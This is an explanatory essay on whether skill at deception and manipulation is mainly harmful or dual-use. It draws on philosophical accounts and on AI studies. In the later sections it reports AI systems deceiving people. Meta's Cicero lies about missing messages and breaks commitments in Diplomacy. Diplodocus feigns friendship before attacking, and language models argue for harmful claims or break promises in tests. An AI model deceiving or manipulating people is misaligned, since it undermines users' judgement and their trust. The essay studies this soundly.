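# Is skill at deception and manipulation mainly harmful, or dual-use?

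## The question and its terms

Deception and manipulation are ways of influencing other people, and some people are much better at them than others. Swindlers use this skill, and so do card players, negotiators, novelists and the staff who train companies to resist fraud. Some researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) list it among the dangerous abilities that an AI system might acquire. Others describe AI persuasion, a broader skill that includes deception and manipulation, as dual-use, meaning that it has substantial good and bad uses.

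One email can show the difficulty. An office manager gets a message falsely claiming that the firm's building insurance lapses at midnight because nobody has paid the premium, and that she can still pay through a link. If the email fools her, it is because she fears she has missed a payment and clicks before checking. A thief might send it to steal her password. The firm's security team might send an email with the same wording to find out who needs training, with a link that opens a page explaining the trick. Both senders need to know what worries an office manager and how a real insurer writes.

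### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and lying

Persuasion is intentional influence on beliefs or behaviour through communication. A neighbour who asks for a signature on a petition is persuading, whether her methods are honest or dishonest. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses the word in this broad sense and distinguishes persuasion from coercion, which leaves the target no realistic way to resist.

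Rational persuasion works openly, through evidence and reasons that the other person can inspect and reject. A pharmacist does this when she recommends the cheaper drug and points to the identical active ingredient on both boxes. Rational persuasion can still lead to harm. In an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, someone accepts good reasons for feeding a child a nutritious meal but has no way of knowing about the child's allergy.

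Manipulation is influence that bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias, a fear or a false belief. A fitness coach who shames a client about his body to make him train harder is manipulating him. The same coach may also cite sound medical evidence in the same conversation. El-Sayed and colleagues give this example and concede that manipulation and rational persuasion are hard to separate in practice.

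Philosophers do not agree on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three families, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Each leaves out familiar cases. If manipulation must be hidden, then nagging and guilt trips do not count, since the target notices them. Accounts based on trickery do not obviously cover peer pressure, and those based on pressure do not cover misdirection. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen concludes that manipulation has no set of necessary and sufficient conditions, only a greater or lesser resemblance to clear cases. The definition above covers both tricks and pressure, but its breadth makes some borderline cases hard to classify. For example, a gruesome anti-smoking advertisement works on feeling and may convey no new information,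 yet it is not obviously manipulative.

Deception is intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the traditional definition, which adds that the deceiver must know or believe the belief to be false, so an honest mistake does not count. Deception does not require words. Kant's example is a person who packs a bag as if for a holiday in order to catch a thief. Silence can deceive, and so can a true statement. For example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary had a date with him last night, but she answers, truthfully, that he has had glandular fever for two weeks.

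Lying is a narrower term than deception. On the traditional definition, to lie is to tell another person something one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. A schoolgirl who says she has no homework when she does is lying even if her mother doesn't believe her. Deceiving someone requires actually causing a false belief. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the comrade is elsewhere, but the comrade turns out to be there. The prisoner lied, but he did not deceive the guards about the hiding place. Skill at deception therefore depends on results, and someone who lies often but convinces no one lacks it.

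It is disputed whether all manipulation is deceptive and whether all deception is manipulative. The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in 1980 that manipulation is inherently deceptive, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. El-Sayed and colleagues hold that it need not be, since playing on someone's emotions does not always give them a false belief. A mother who tries to make her grown-up son feel guilty by telling him, truthfully, that she will spend Sunday alone unless he visits may plant no false belief. El-Sayed and colleagues do treat deception as a special case of manipulation, and so does *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). Bluffing in poker is a harder case. A player who bets heavily on a weak hand wants the others to believe that it is strong. If they fold, they may have reasoned well from misleading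 evidence, and the bluff need not have played on any fear or bias. It is still manipulation on a definition that counts every misrepresentation as an assault on reasoning. It seems more useful to say that deception and manipulation overlap, because the insurance email both plants a false belief and plays on a fear, and that difference from the bluff matters to its target.

### Ability, willingness, propensity and efficacy

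"Good at manipulation" can describe four different things. Ability is what a person or system can do when trying. Willingness is whether a system deceives or manipulates when asked. Propensity is how often it does so under given conditions, including when nobody asks it to. Efficacy is how much an attempt changes the target's beliefs or actions.

In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) measured willingness, which they call propensity. They instructed language models, the systems behind chatbots, to argue for 600 statements, which ranged from harmless facts to incitements to violence. A second model played a sceptical user, and a third judged whether each reply was an attempt to persuade. Every model argued for the harmless statements. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, tried to persuade the user of 59 of the 100 plainly harmful ones. When the researchers turned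 the same 100 topics into requests for direct help, it refused every one. Newer models may behave differently. The study also does not establish efficacy, because the arguments were not tested on people.

Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, measured both propensity and efficacy with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants read information cards that favoured one side of a question. Others discussed it with the model Gemini 3 Pro, which was always given a hidden goal. It was also told either to use specific manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt or fear, or not to deceive. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one such technique when it was told to use them, compared with 8.8% when it was told not to deceive.

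The manipulative version gave more than three times as many manipulative replies as the other, but on public policy the researchers found no significant difference between them, and both beat the cards on most measures. The manipulative version did better on one of four measures in the financial task, and it reversed more opinions in a task about food supplements. At least in these settings, then, how often a model manipulates is a poor guide to how well the manipulation works. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their efficacy measure is also limited because it counts every change of mind, including changes that followed from good arguments.

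The dispute over whether the skill is "harmful by default" is mainly about ability, and neither experiment measures ability directly. A developer can train a model to refuse manipulative requests without changing its underlying ability, and a model can be willing to manipulate people but bad at it.

### Dual-use, and three readings of "harmful by default"

The term dual-use comes from biosecurity and arms control, where it describes materials and research that serve legitimate science but could also serve an attack. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies the term to deceptive programs. Its example is a computer-game character that deceives players to sharpen their judgement. Someone could use the same mechanism to deceive people outside the game. The paper concludes that safeguards should depend on what a system could enable, whatever its makers intend.

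Most writers who call these skills dual-use are talking about persuasion in general. Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan, in *Can AI persuade us?*, call AI persuasion dual-use because the abilities that spread misleading claims can also correct them. *AI Deception* (2025) mentions education and negotiation as constructive uses of persuasion, and adds that the same skill can be used to deceive. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025) applies the point to its own program, saying that someone could combine the program's steps (planning a case, selecting evidence and rebutting objections) with profiles of individual users to exploit their biases. These examples support calling persuasion dual-use, but they do not establish that skill at deception or manipulation, taken separately from honest argument, has substantial good uses.

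Nor does the label "dual-use" settle how much harm a skill does. Research on dangerous pathogens is dual-use, and governments control it tightly. A skill can have substantial benefits and do more harm than good all the same, so the two labels in the debate are not strict opposites. "Harmful by default" needs unpacking as well, because people who use such phrases may mean any of these:

- The act claim: each exercise of the skill wrongs someone unless a special condition holds, such as the target's having agreed to play a game.
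- The use claim: the skill's actual uses do more harm than good.
- The balance claim: more of this skill in the world helps attackers more than defenders.

The act claim is a moral claim, and philosophers disagree about whether manipulation is even typically bad. The use claim is about everything people and systems actually do with the skill, taken together. The balance claim is about what happens when the supply of the skill grows, and it compares two groups.

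Any one of these claims can be true while the others are false. Suppose doctors became very good at scaring smokers into quitting by making them far more afraid than the facts justify. Only the act claim would be true in this case. Patients might have a complaint, because the doctors bypassed their judgement, but the practice would save lives and give fraudsters no ability they lacked.

Now suppose that nearly all uses of the skill are at poker tables and in theatres and need no excuse, but that a few frauds do more harm than all the poker and theatre do good. Suppose too that fraudsters already write as well as fraud requires, while banks' security teams do not. Spreading the skill further would then help the defenders, and only the use claim would be true. For only the balance claim to be true, the uses so far must be mostly innocent and beneficial, but as the skill gets cheaper it must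 help people who can now write to ten million strangers in their own languages, and do little for anyone trying to stop them.

### Where the question came from

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed that developers test general-purpose AI models for dangerous capabilities before releasing them. Its table of nine such capabilities lists deception and "persuasion & manipulation" separately, alongside others such as cyber-attack and weapons acquisition. The deception entry covers making up believable false statements, predicting how a lie will affect someone, and keeping track of what to withhold. The persuasion and manipulation entry covers shaping beliefs, "even towards untrue beliefs", and getting people to do things they would not otherwise do. The researchers describe most of the listed capabilities as offensive. They left out generically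 useful ones such as understanding text, although a swindler needs that too.

The same paper distinguishes a model's capabilities from its propensity to use them for harm. It recommends treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues aims of its own. This is a cautious rule for testing, and it is compatible with the skill having good uses.

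Later lists still include deception but define it differently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines it as an ability to misrepresent information systematically when that brings some advantage. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a broader definition from Peter Park and colleagues, which includes bluffs and feints as well as cheating on safety tests. It then puts many of the malicious uses under a separate heading, "persuasion and manipulation". Two lists that both include deception can therefore cover different behaviour.

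The balance claim takes its form from another debate, about which technologies favour defence. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues in *d/acc* (2025) for building technologies that shift the balance from offence towards defence without handing more power to central authorities. He thinks that democratic and liberal institutions do best where defence is easy. It is easiest to judge whether a technology favours defence when it plainly belongs to one side, as a vaccine does, and harder when the same email can be used in an attack or a drill.

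### What turns on the answer

A developer whose model has become good at deceiving or manipulating can try to remove the skill, restrict it, only measure it, or leave it alone. Shevlane and colleagues describe ways to remove or restrict it: changing the training data or tasks, training a weaker model, limiting the terms of release, or withholding the model.

The three claims support different choices. The act claim alone is a reason to forbid certain conduct, but gives little reason to prevent the skill from existing. The balance claim supports limiting the supply of the skill even if most users are blameless. The use claim alone supports targeting the particular uses that cause harm. A developer who does not yet know which claim holds has reason to measure the skill without restricting it, and leaving the skill alone makes sense if attackers already have as much of it as they need.

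Removal also makes sense only if a developer can take out the manipulative skill without the honest kind. Otherwise, the developer would lose benefits of persuasive models that Kowal and colleagues list, such as helping people to stop smoking and talking them out of false conspiracy theories. Restriction keeps these benefits, but the developer has to tell users apart. The thief's insurance email has the same text as the security team's, so a workable rule would have to consider who is asking, whether the employer has agreed, and where the link leads.

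## When deceiving or manipulating someone is wrong

The act claim is that each use of the skill wrongs someone unless a special condition holds. To test it, we have to ask what makes deception and manipulation wrong in ordinary cases and which cases are exceptions.

Philosophers disagree about how strong the presumption against manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests the views on an FBI interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. If manipulation were absolutely wrong, he would have to let the bomb go off, and few philosophers accept that. On a weaker view, manipulation is always wrong to some extent ("pro tanto" wrong), but other considerations can outweigh this. The interrogator may then go ahead, though he should use an honest method if one would work as well. On a third view, manipulation is only presumptively wrong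 ("prima facie" wrong), and the presumption can disappear altogether. The interrogator would then have no moral reason to look for an honest method.

The philosopher Marcia Baron defends a combination of the two weaker views. On her view, trickery in sport and playing on the audience's emotions in drama are not wrong at all, while manipulation elsewhere is wrong to some extent but sometimes justified. The act claim is close to her view because it also starts from a presumption and allows exceptions.

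### Why deception is wrong

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on lying and deception sets moral questions aside, but some of the definitions it covers explain what the liar does wrong. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan describe lying as a breach of faith, because it violates the listener's right to expect that speakers believe what they assert. Charles Fried compares assertion to promising. In his view, a speaker implicitly promises that a statement is true, so a liar breaks that promise while making it.

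Breach of trust explains why a friend's lie can hurt even if it does no other damage. It explains less about deception without words. Suppose a man is selling a car that starts badly when cold, and he warms up the engine before the buyer arrives. He has not given her his word about anything, but she buys the car because he led her to believe that it starts well.

Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist, held that a liar violates the other person's freedom to judge. He was writing about false statements, but the car buyer can make the same complaint. She still chooses, but the seller has taken away some of her control over the choice, because she isn't getting what she thinks she is choosing.

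Deception can also have bad consequences. The buyer may be stranded on a cold morning, and she may trust the next seller less even if he is honest. But if she moves somewhere hot and later sells the car at a profit, she loses nothing from the deception, though she could still resent it. Bad consequences alone therefore give weak support to the claim that each act of deception wrongs its target. Broken trust and lost control support it better, since at least one of them is present in nearly every case.

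### What counts as manipulation

The wrong of manipulation is harder to explain, because the explanation depends on which account of manipulation is right.

One account defines manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. The clearest example is a subliminal advertisement that makes people buy a drink without noticing the message, although such advertisements probably do not work as people imagine. By this standard, hardly any everyday tactic is manipulative. Someone who gives in to a guilt trip, for example, has usually thought about it. Widening the definition to cover all non-rational influence includes too much, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. A smart suit at an interview is poor evidence of what the applicant is like from day to day, but it would be odd to call wearing one manipulation.

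*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2018) defines manipulation as hidden influence that subverts another person's power to decide. This covers influences that people rarely notice, such as how a risk is worded. There is some evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation if the surgeon says that 90% survive than if she says that 10% die. A surgeon who picks the first wording in order to get a yes is influencing the patient in a way he probably won't detect. She has to word the odds somehow, but that doesn't excuse her, just as being unable to avoid bumping into people on a packed train doesn't entitle a man to bump a rival for a job out of the door.

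Some philosophers say manipulation requires only that the manipulator's intention be hidden, so that nagging can count even though the target notices it. But a teenager who nags for a new phone doesn't hide what he wants.

Robert Noggle treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. In 1996 he argued that to manipulate someone is to try to make their beliefs, attention or emotions fall short of an ideal. A belief falls short if it is false, attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice, and an emotion if it does not suit the situation. Shakespeare's Iago manipulates Othello in this sense by giving him false beliefs and making him jealous without cause.

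Noggle's account has more difficulty with pressure. A husband may truthfully tell his wife that he will sulk for a week if she goes on a trip, and she may sensibly decide that the trip isn't worth it. In 2025 Noggle extended his account to cover people who give in to pressure against their better judgement, which he also regards as a mistake. The wife makes no such mistake, yet her husband seems to have manipulated her.

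On Noggle's original account, influence is manipulative when it is faulty by the influencer's own standards. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, considers this the most significant recent attempt to clarify the idea of manipulation. But it oddly implies that a man who sincerely believes a safe vaccine is deadly, and terrifies his neighbour about it, is not manipulating her, because he thinks her terror is appropriate. Other philosophers use an objective standard, by which he is manipulating her. Anne Barnhill suggests that people use the word "manipulation" inconsistently in such cases.

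Barnhill's own definition adds that the fault is typically, or probably in the circumstances, against the target's interests. This fits a salesman who gets a customer overexcited about a kitchen he can't afford. It less clearly fits a friend who exaggerates a woman's fears to stop her going back to a violent partner. The friend seems to be manipulating her, but for her own good. Barnhill could reply that exaggerated fear is typically bad for people, even if it helps in this case.

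Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, accepts that manipulation can be overt and argues that what distinguishes it is carelessness. The manipulator wants a result and does not care whether the method shows the target any reason to go along with it. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk renames this feature "indifference", because "carelessness" suggested laziness and many manipulators plan with great care. His account covers people who share fake news to show which group they belong to, even if they don't want anyone to believe a falsehood, because they don't care whether the story is true. But the account also seems to cover a host who dims the lights and plays music to relax her guests. She isn't trying to show them reasons to relax, yet few people would accuse her of manipulating them.

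Other philosophers emphasise pressure that falls short of coercion. In an example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. She isn't convinced that she needs it, but she takes it because she is intimidated. Most of the philosophers who discuss pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation, so they can accept that Iago manipulates Othello without pressuring him.

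Shlomo Cohen's 2025 book treats manipulation as a matter of degree and compares it to operating a person like a machine. An influence is more manipulative if, for example, it exploits a weakness or conceals how it works. Cohen counts it as manipulation to use non-rational influence to calm someone's insecurities in company, so a host who plays music to relax her guests may be mildly manipulating them. He therefore thinks that manipulation is not typically bad, and that it seems bad only because people think of extreme examples. One objection is that in ordinary speech, calling someone manipulative is a criticism.

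Like Cohen, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that manipulation can be defined precisely. In 2025, he proposed a legal right against manipulation and argued that an approximate definition is enough if it identifies the practices governments should regulate. He applies the proposal to "sludge", making an action needlessly difficult to discourage it; for example, a company might hide its cancellation page. Such a definition may work well for regulators, but it can't be used to judge a guilt-tripping parent, whom no government should regulate.

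The act claim depends heavily on which of these accounts is right. On Noggle's account, manipulating someone means trying to make them go wrong, and it is easy to see why that would need an excuse. But if Cohen is right, most manipulation is more like the host's music, and the act claim is false in those cases.

### Process harm and outcome harm

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from persuasion. Outcome harm comes from the results of persuasion. Process harm comes from how the persuasion works, and consists of damage to a person's autonomy or to the integrity of their thinking. An AI system that gives someone good reasons to eat more healthily causes outcome harm without process harm if she goes on to develop an eating disorder. A friend who exaggerates the danger of a woman's violent partner causes process harm by damaging her judgement, while protecting her from injury.

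El-Sayed and colleagues hold that rational persuasion does no process harm as long as the listener can follow it. They regard burying someone in technical terms as closer to disguised manipulation. They urge developers to pay more attention to process harm, partly because outcomes depend so much on circumstances. For example, encouraging calorie counting may help one user but endanger another who is already underweight. They also argue that exploiting biases makes bad outcomes more likely, and that consensus against process harm is widespread.

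That consensus is weaker among philosophers than El-Sayed and colleagues suggest. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum argue in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* that online manipulation can cost people money but does deeper harm to their autonomy. A reply, *Autonomy and online manipulation*, objects that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous. On this view, experiments are needed to determine whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy.

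Sarah Buss argues that manipulation does not take away a person's choice and usually depends on the target making one. She adds that an autonomous person would not reasonably object to all manipulation, since courtship involves a good deal of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a reply: false beliefs make it harder for people to achieve their own aims, which is a loss of autonomy of some kind. This reply works well for the car buyer, who wanted a reliable car, but not for the host's guests, who wanted a pleasant evening and got one.

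Massimo Renzo argues instead that manipulation is wrong because the manipulator leaves the target able to reason but uses her reasoning for his own ends. Even the well-meaning friend does this, because she imposes her own aim of keeping the other woman safe. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is never wrong in itself and is wrong only when it infringes some other right. On her view, the thief's insurance email might wrong the office manager only because he uses it to steal from her. To make this convincing, Gibert has to identify an independent right that is infringed in every clear case of wrongful manipulation, including the sulking husband's.

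The act claim depends on something like process harm. If manipulation is wrong only because of its outcomes, or because it infringes other rights, we have no reason to presume that each use of the skill wrongs someone, and we would have to judge case by case. If process harm is real, even manipulation meant kindly needs an excuse.

### Five possible excuses

Philosophers have suggested several conditions under which a deceiver does nothing wrong, or at least does not lie. Five recur:

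- Consent: the target agreed to the deception, as players do in a game that involves bluffing.
- Expectation: the target already expects falsehoods, as hardened negotiators do.
- No assertion: the deceiver does not claim that anything false is true.
- Benefit: the deception is good for the target.
- Forfeiture: the target has lost any claim to the truth, for example by threatening a life.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces versions of the excuses of consent, benefit and forfeiture to Grotius. He held that a false statement is not strictly a lie if it does not violate the listener's right to judge freely. Many philosophers find this definition too narrow, since it seems possible to lie to a murderer even if he has forfeited that right. It is simpler to call such a statement a lie and then ask whether the speaker has an excuse.

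The table applies the five conditions to a surprise party, a placebo (a dummy pill that the patient believes is a real drug), a lie to a murderer about where his victim is hiding, and a husband's lie about his wife's dress.

| Condition | Surprise party | Placebo | Murderer at the door | Kind lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Not given, but often safe to presume | Not given, and risky to presume | No | Not given, and sometimes safe to presume |
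| Expectation | No | Usually no | Possibly | Possibly |
| No assertion | Usually fails | Can be met | Fails | Fails |
| Benefit | Usually | Possibly | No | Possibly |
| Forfeiture | No | No | Yes, on Grotius's view | No |

Friends planning a surprise party tell the guest of honour that they are taking her to a quiet dinner. This is normally excusable because they have good reason to think that she would have agreed to the deception. Grotius called this tacit consent, and he used it to defend someone who comforts a sick friend with a falsehood. It also helps that the deception lasts only a few hours and that the friends reveal it themselves. Benefiting her isn't a sufficient excuse, because if she has often said that she hates surprises, they wrong her even if she ends up enjoying the party.

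A doctor who gives a patient a dummy pill may also mean well, but he has less reason to presume consent, because she came to him for treatment and many patients want to know what they are taking. He also can't rely on her agreement to take the pill, since medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines consent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A volunteer in a drug trial who knows that half the group will get a dummy pill, however, has agreed not to know which pill she gets.

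If the doctor said only "take two a day", he would assert nothing false, so he would not be lying, but he would still be deceiving her. The same is true of the man who warmed up his car's engine. Without an assertion, there is no breach of trust of the kind Fried describes, but the person deceived still loses control.

A person's expectation of being deceived is a weak excuse for deceiving them. If it were enough, a notorious liar would wrong nobody who knew his reputation. Thomas Carson makes a related objection to Chisholm and Feehan's definition of lying, arguing that it implies such a person cannot even lie to people who he knows distrust him. An office manager who gets a fraudulent email every morning expects another tomorrow, but she hasn't agreed to it. Expectation seems to excuse deception only when the target also accepts the practice, and in that case the excuse is their consent.

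Philosophers have disagreed for centuries about whether it is wrong to lie to a murderer who comes to the door looking for his victim. Augustine, Aquinas and Kant held that it is, while Benjamin Constant, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick held that such a lie is permissible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant did allow a false statement in a similar case. If a thief has a man by the throat and asks where his money is, and the man says he has none, Kant says this is not a lie, because the thief has no right to demand the truth.

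Those who would lie to the murderer can justify it in two ways. They can say that he has forfeited his claim to the truth, so the lie does not wrong him. Or they can say that the lie wrongs him slightly, but that saving a life matters far more. If a truthful answer would delay him just as well, only the second justification gives a reason to prefer it to the lie. Forfeiture must also have limits, since being allowed to mislead the murderer about his victim's hiding place does not entitle someone to cheat him in a sale.

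Kind lies can be hard to judge even when the stakes are small. Linguists call a lie prosocial if it protects social life instead of harming it. In one of their examples, Teresa tries on a new dress and asks her husband Jacobo whether it looks good. He thinks it is ugly and too tight, but he says yes. If they are at the door and already late for a party, she can do little with the truth and may only want reassurance. If she still has the receipt and is deciding whether to keep the dress, his lie prevents her from making an informed choice. In both cases, she will trust his compliments less if she finds out.

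The same reasoning applies to telling a dying man whatever he needs to hear to die in peace. The lie could keep him from changing his will or telephoning his brother, even if some people would call it a white lie. Some polite untruths deceive nobody, as when a servant tells an unwelcome visitor that "Madam is not at home" and both understand this to mean that she doesn't want to see him.

Some of these excuses carry over to manipulation. A man can hire a fitness coach and ask her to shame him into training. El-Sayed and colleagues note that many people willingly submit to persuasion in coaching and weight management. The terrorist with the bomb has arguably lost any right to complain if her interrogator manipulates her. But consent to manipulation is harder to keep valid, because the manipulator may use the same skill to obtain it or to stop the target from withdrawing it.

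### The definitional trap

The philosopher Allen Wood argues against definitions of manipulation that build in wrongness, such as "wrongful influence". He thinks words such as "manipulation" should refer to objective facts about a situation, which can then serve as reasons for condemning or approving of it. If manipulation meant wrongful influence, skill at it would be skill at wronging people. It would then be harmful by definition, and the preceding reasoning would be unnecessary.

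The insurance email shows the problem with the moralised definition. If the security team's drill is justified, then on that definition the thief manipulates the office manager and the security team does not, although both send her the same words. A developer whose model can write that email would learn nothing from being told that skill at manipulation is harmful, because they still wouldn't know whether the model's skill at writing such emails is harmful.

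A very broad definition fails in the opposite way. The psychologist David Buss and his colleagues have used "manipulation" more or less as a synonym for influence. A therapist who treats fear of flying has to know what frightens her patients and what calms them. If knowing what moves people counts as skill at manipulation, she has that skill, as do most good teachers and nurses, and the act claim is obviously false.

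A more useful definition of manipulation picks out a feature that people have separate reasons to object to, such as bypassing or weakening someone's reasoning. A therapist treating a fear of flying does not manipulate her patient if she explains turbulence and takes him to watch planes land. If she invents accident statistics, she deceives him, and we can then ask whether the benefit excuses her. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) gives the selective use of facts as a borderline case. A therapist who mentions only the reassuring facts about flying would be an example.

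*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), a study of chatbots, separates whether an influence is manipulation from whether it is wrong. It first assesses whether the influence is manipulation by looking at how hidden it is, whether it exploits a weakness, and whether it is tailored to the person. Whether the influence is wrong then depends on whom it benefits, how vulnerable the user is, whether the user can reverse the resulting action, and how unequal the two sides are in power.

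Researchers recruited 1,035 people in the United States and Britain to discuss everyday problems with GPT-4o. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. In some conditions, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics to pursue a hidden aim, which was either prosocial or harmful, such as making the user more dependent on the chatbot. They also ran four existing methods of detecting manipulation on the conversations, but the results did not correspond to how much participants' beliefs changed.

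The design counts a hidden aim as manipulation even when it benefits the user. The act claim requires this if kind manipulation is to need an excuse. But the study's own example of a prosocial reply, to a user who says she is lonely, is supportive advice that respects her autonomy. On most of the accounts above, such advice isn't manipulation, even if the company behind the chatbot hasn't disclosed its reason for giving it.

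## Bluffing and betrayal in strategy games

Games are the clearest case in which consent excuses deception. It is harder to say whether fooling people elsewhere takes the same skill as winning games, and whether an AI system that deceives in a game will also deceive outside it.

### Why poker players bluff

A short calculation shows why a good poker player has to bluff, and how often, even without reading an opponent's nerves. Suppose Anna and Ben are in the last round of betting and the pot holds $100. Anna has either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one. Ben has a middling hand, which beats only the worthless one. Anna bets $100. Ben can fold, which gives her the pot, or call by putting in $100 of his own.

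If Ben calls and Anna is bluffing, he gains the pot and her bet, $200 in total. If she has the unbeatable hand, he loses $100. Let q be the share of Anna's bets that are bluffs. Ben's average gain from calling is 200q − 100(1 − q), while folding gains him nothing. The two choices are equally good when q is 1/3. For any pot P and bet B, they are equally good when q(P + B) = (1 − q)B, which gives q = B/(P + 2B).

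If Anna bluffs more often than this, Ben profits by calling every time. If she bluffs less often, he can fold every time, and her strong hands never win more than the existing pot. Suppose half of her hands are unbeatable and the rest are worthless. If she bets only on the unbeatable hands and Ben always folds, she wins $100 half the time, an average of $50 a hand. If she also bets on half of the worthless hands, a third of her bets are bluffs, and she averages $75 a hand whatever Ben does.

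This calculation doesn't depend on Ben's fears or biases, and Anna needs no ill will towards him. It isn't even clear that she deceives him. If Ben understands the game, he correctly gives each bet a one-in-three chance of being a bluff, so he has no false belief about her cards even though he doesn't know what they are. Bluffs between ordinary players are often less innocent, since people misjudge each other and play on each other's nerves.

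Poker programs learned to bluff through optimisation. In 2017 a program called Libratus beat top professionals at two-player Texas Hold'em. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes Noam Brown, who led its development, as saying that people usually bet between a quarter of the pot and the whole pot, but Libratus would sometimes bet about $10,000 into a pot of $100. By the formula above, almost half of bets that size can be bluffs. The paper counts these bets among the strategies that programs can invent simply by optimising for reward.

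Libratus beat professional poker players even though, at the end of each day, its developers gave them a record of every hand it had held. This kind of bluffing works even against people who know it is going on, but a swindler would soon fail if his victims could read his notes every evening. Skill at such bluffing would therefore be of little use to him, which makes poker a weak example of deception as a dual-use skill.

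### Cicero and the game of Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy depends much more on talk. Seven players each control a European power just before the First World War. Each turn, they negotiate, often in private, and then reveal their orders simultaneously. A player wins by capturing enough of the territories known as supply centres. Because the powers start roughly equal, players need allies, but each is trying to win alone, so alliances tend to end in betrayal.

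In 2022 Meta introduced Cicero, a system that plays Diplomacy and negotiates in English. One part of Cicero planned its moves, a language model wrote messages to match the plan, and a filter removed messages that would harm Cicero's position. Meta meant Cicero to be largely honest, partly for strategic reasons. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop it, told Dharna and colleagues that each lie makes the other player less likely to trust the liar, so lies work only if they are rare.

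*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports that in an online league against people, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

Meta limited what Cicero could say about its future moves by tying its messages to its plans, but Cicero could still deceive by staying silent or lying about the past. When Cicero was about to attack an ally, its language model wrote truthful messages about the attack, but the filter rejected all of them, so Cicero said nothing. After a move that upset an ally, it often apologised and claimed that it hadn't seen the ally's message in time. Zijlstra says this excuse worked surprisingly well if Cicero didn't use it on the same player too often. He presumes that Cicero learned it from human players, who often say the same thing after a silence.

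Peter Park and colleagues make the more serious charge of premeditated deception in their survey *AI Deception*. They found a game in which Cicero, playing France, made a commitment it never intended to keep. Cicero also broke agreements and led one player to think it had a girlfriend, which may have made that player trust it more as a fellow human. Park and colleagues conclude that AI systems can learn to deceive even when their developers try to make them honest.

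Wongkamjan and colleagues asked how much Cicero's messages helped it win. They ran 180 games in which seven copies of Cicero played each other. Four copies were silent, while the other three sent messages in full English, messages about moves only, or random messages from old games. Messages about moves did best, but they added only 0.2 supply centres more than random ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By comparison, playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres.

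Copies of Cicero might respond to messages differently from people, so Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran two dozen games that included human players, who marked which messages were deceptive. Cicero won nearly all of them, which the researchers attribute to its strategy. They found that it was less deceptive and less persuasive than the humans, who could reliably tell which player was the machine.

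These findings are compatible with the charge against Cicero. A few messages are enough to show that it sometimes deceived people, but not that it won by deception. The charge of premeditation is harder to settle. A player may agree to a move in good faith and then think of a better one, and Cicero's plans could change in the same way. Cicero's promise was deceptive from the start only if it was already planning something else when it made the promise.

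People who play Diplomacy consent to lies about troop movements, but they haven't obviously consented to lies about whether an opponent is human.

Diplomacy players can also deceive without words. Meta's Diplodocus plays a version of the game that bans messages. Zijlstra, playing Austria, recalls that Diplodocus entered his territory and then made a series of moves that helped him and had no tactical purpose. He took them as an offer of friendship and lowered his guard, then it launched a crippling attack. Diplodocus may have planned the attack all along, or it may have taken the opportunity when he left himself open.

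Skill at the game can also help defend against deception. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) describes a method that uses Cicero's estimates of how good different moves are to flag proposals that are probably deceptive.

### General-purpose models in games of betrayal

Meta built Cicero to play only Diplomacy. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) tested general-purpose language models with no special training in the game. Each model played France against six copies of a small model. Larger models generally did better, and OpenAI's o3 did best.

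The researchers also tracked promises in eight games for each of four models. One copy of GPT-4o picked out France's promises, and another checked them against France's next orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51%, with the other two in between. Some of the broken promises were probably due to incompetence, since failing to act counted as breaking a promise and models often gave orders that the rules didn't allow. All four models broke about 60% or more of their promises to support another player's units or join an attack, but at most 30% of their promises to stay neutral, which are easier to keep.

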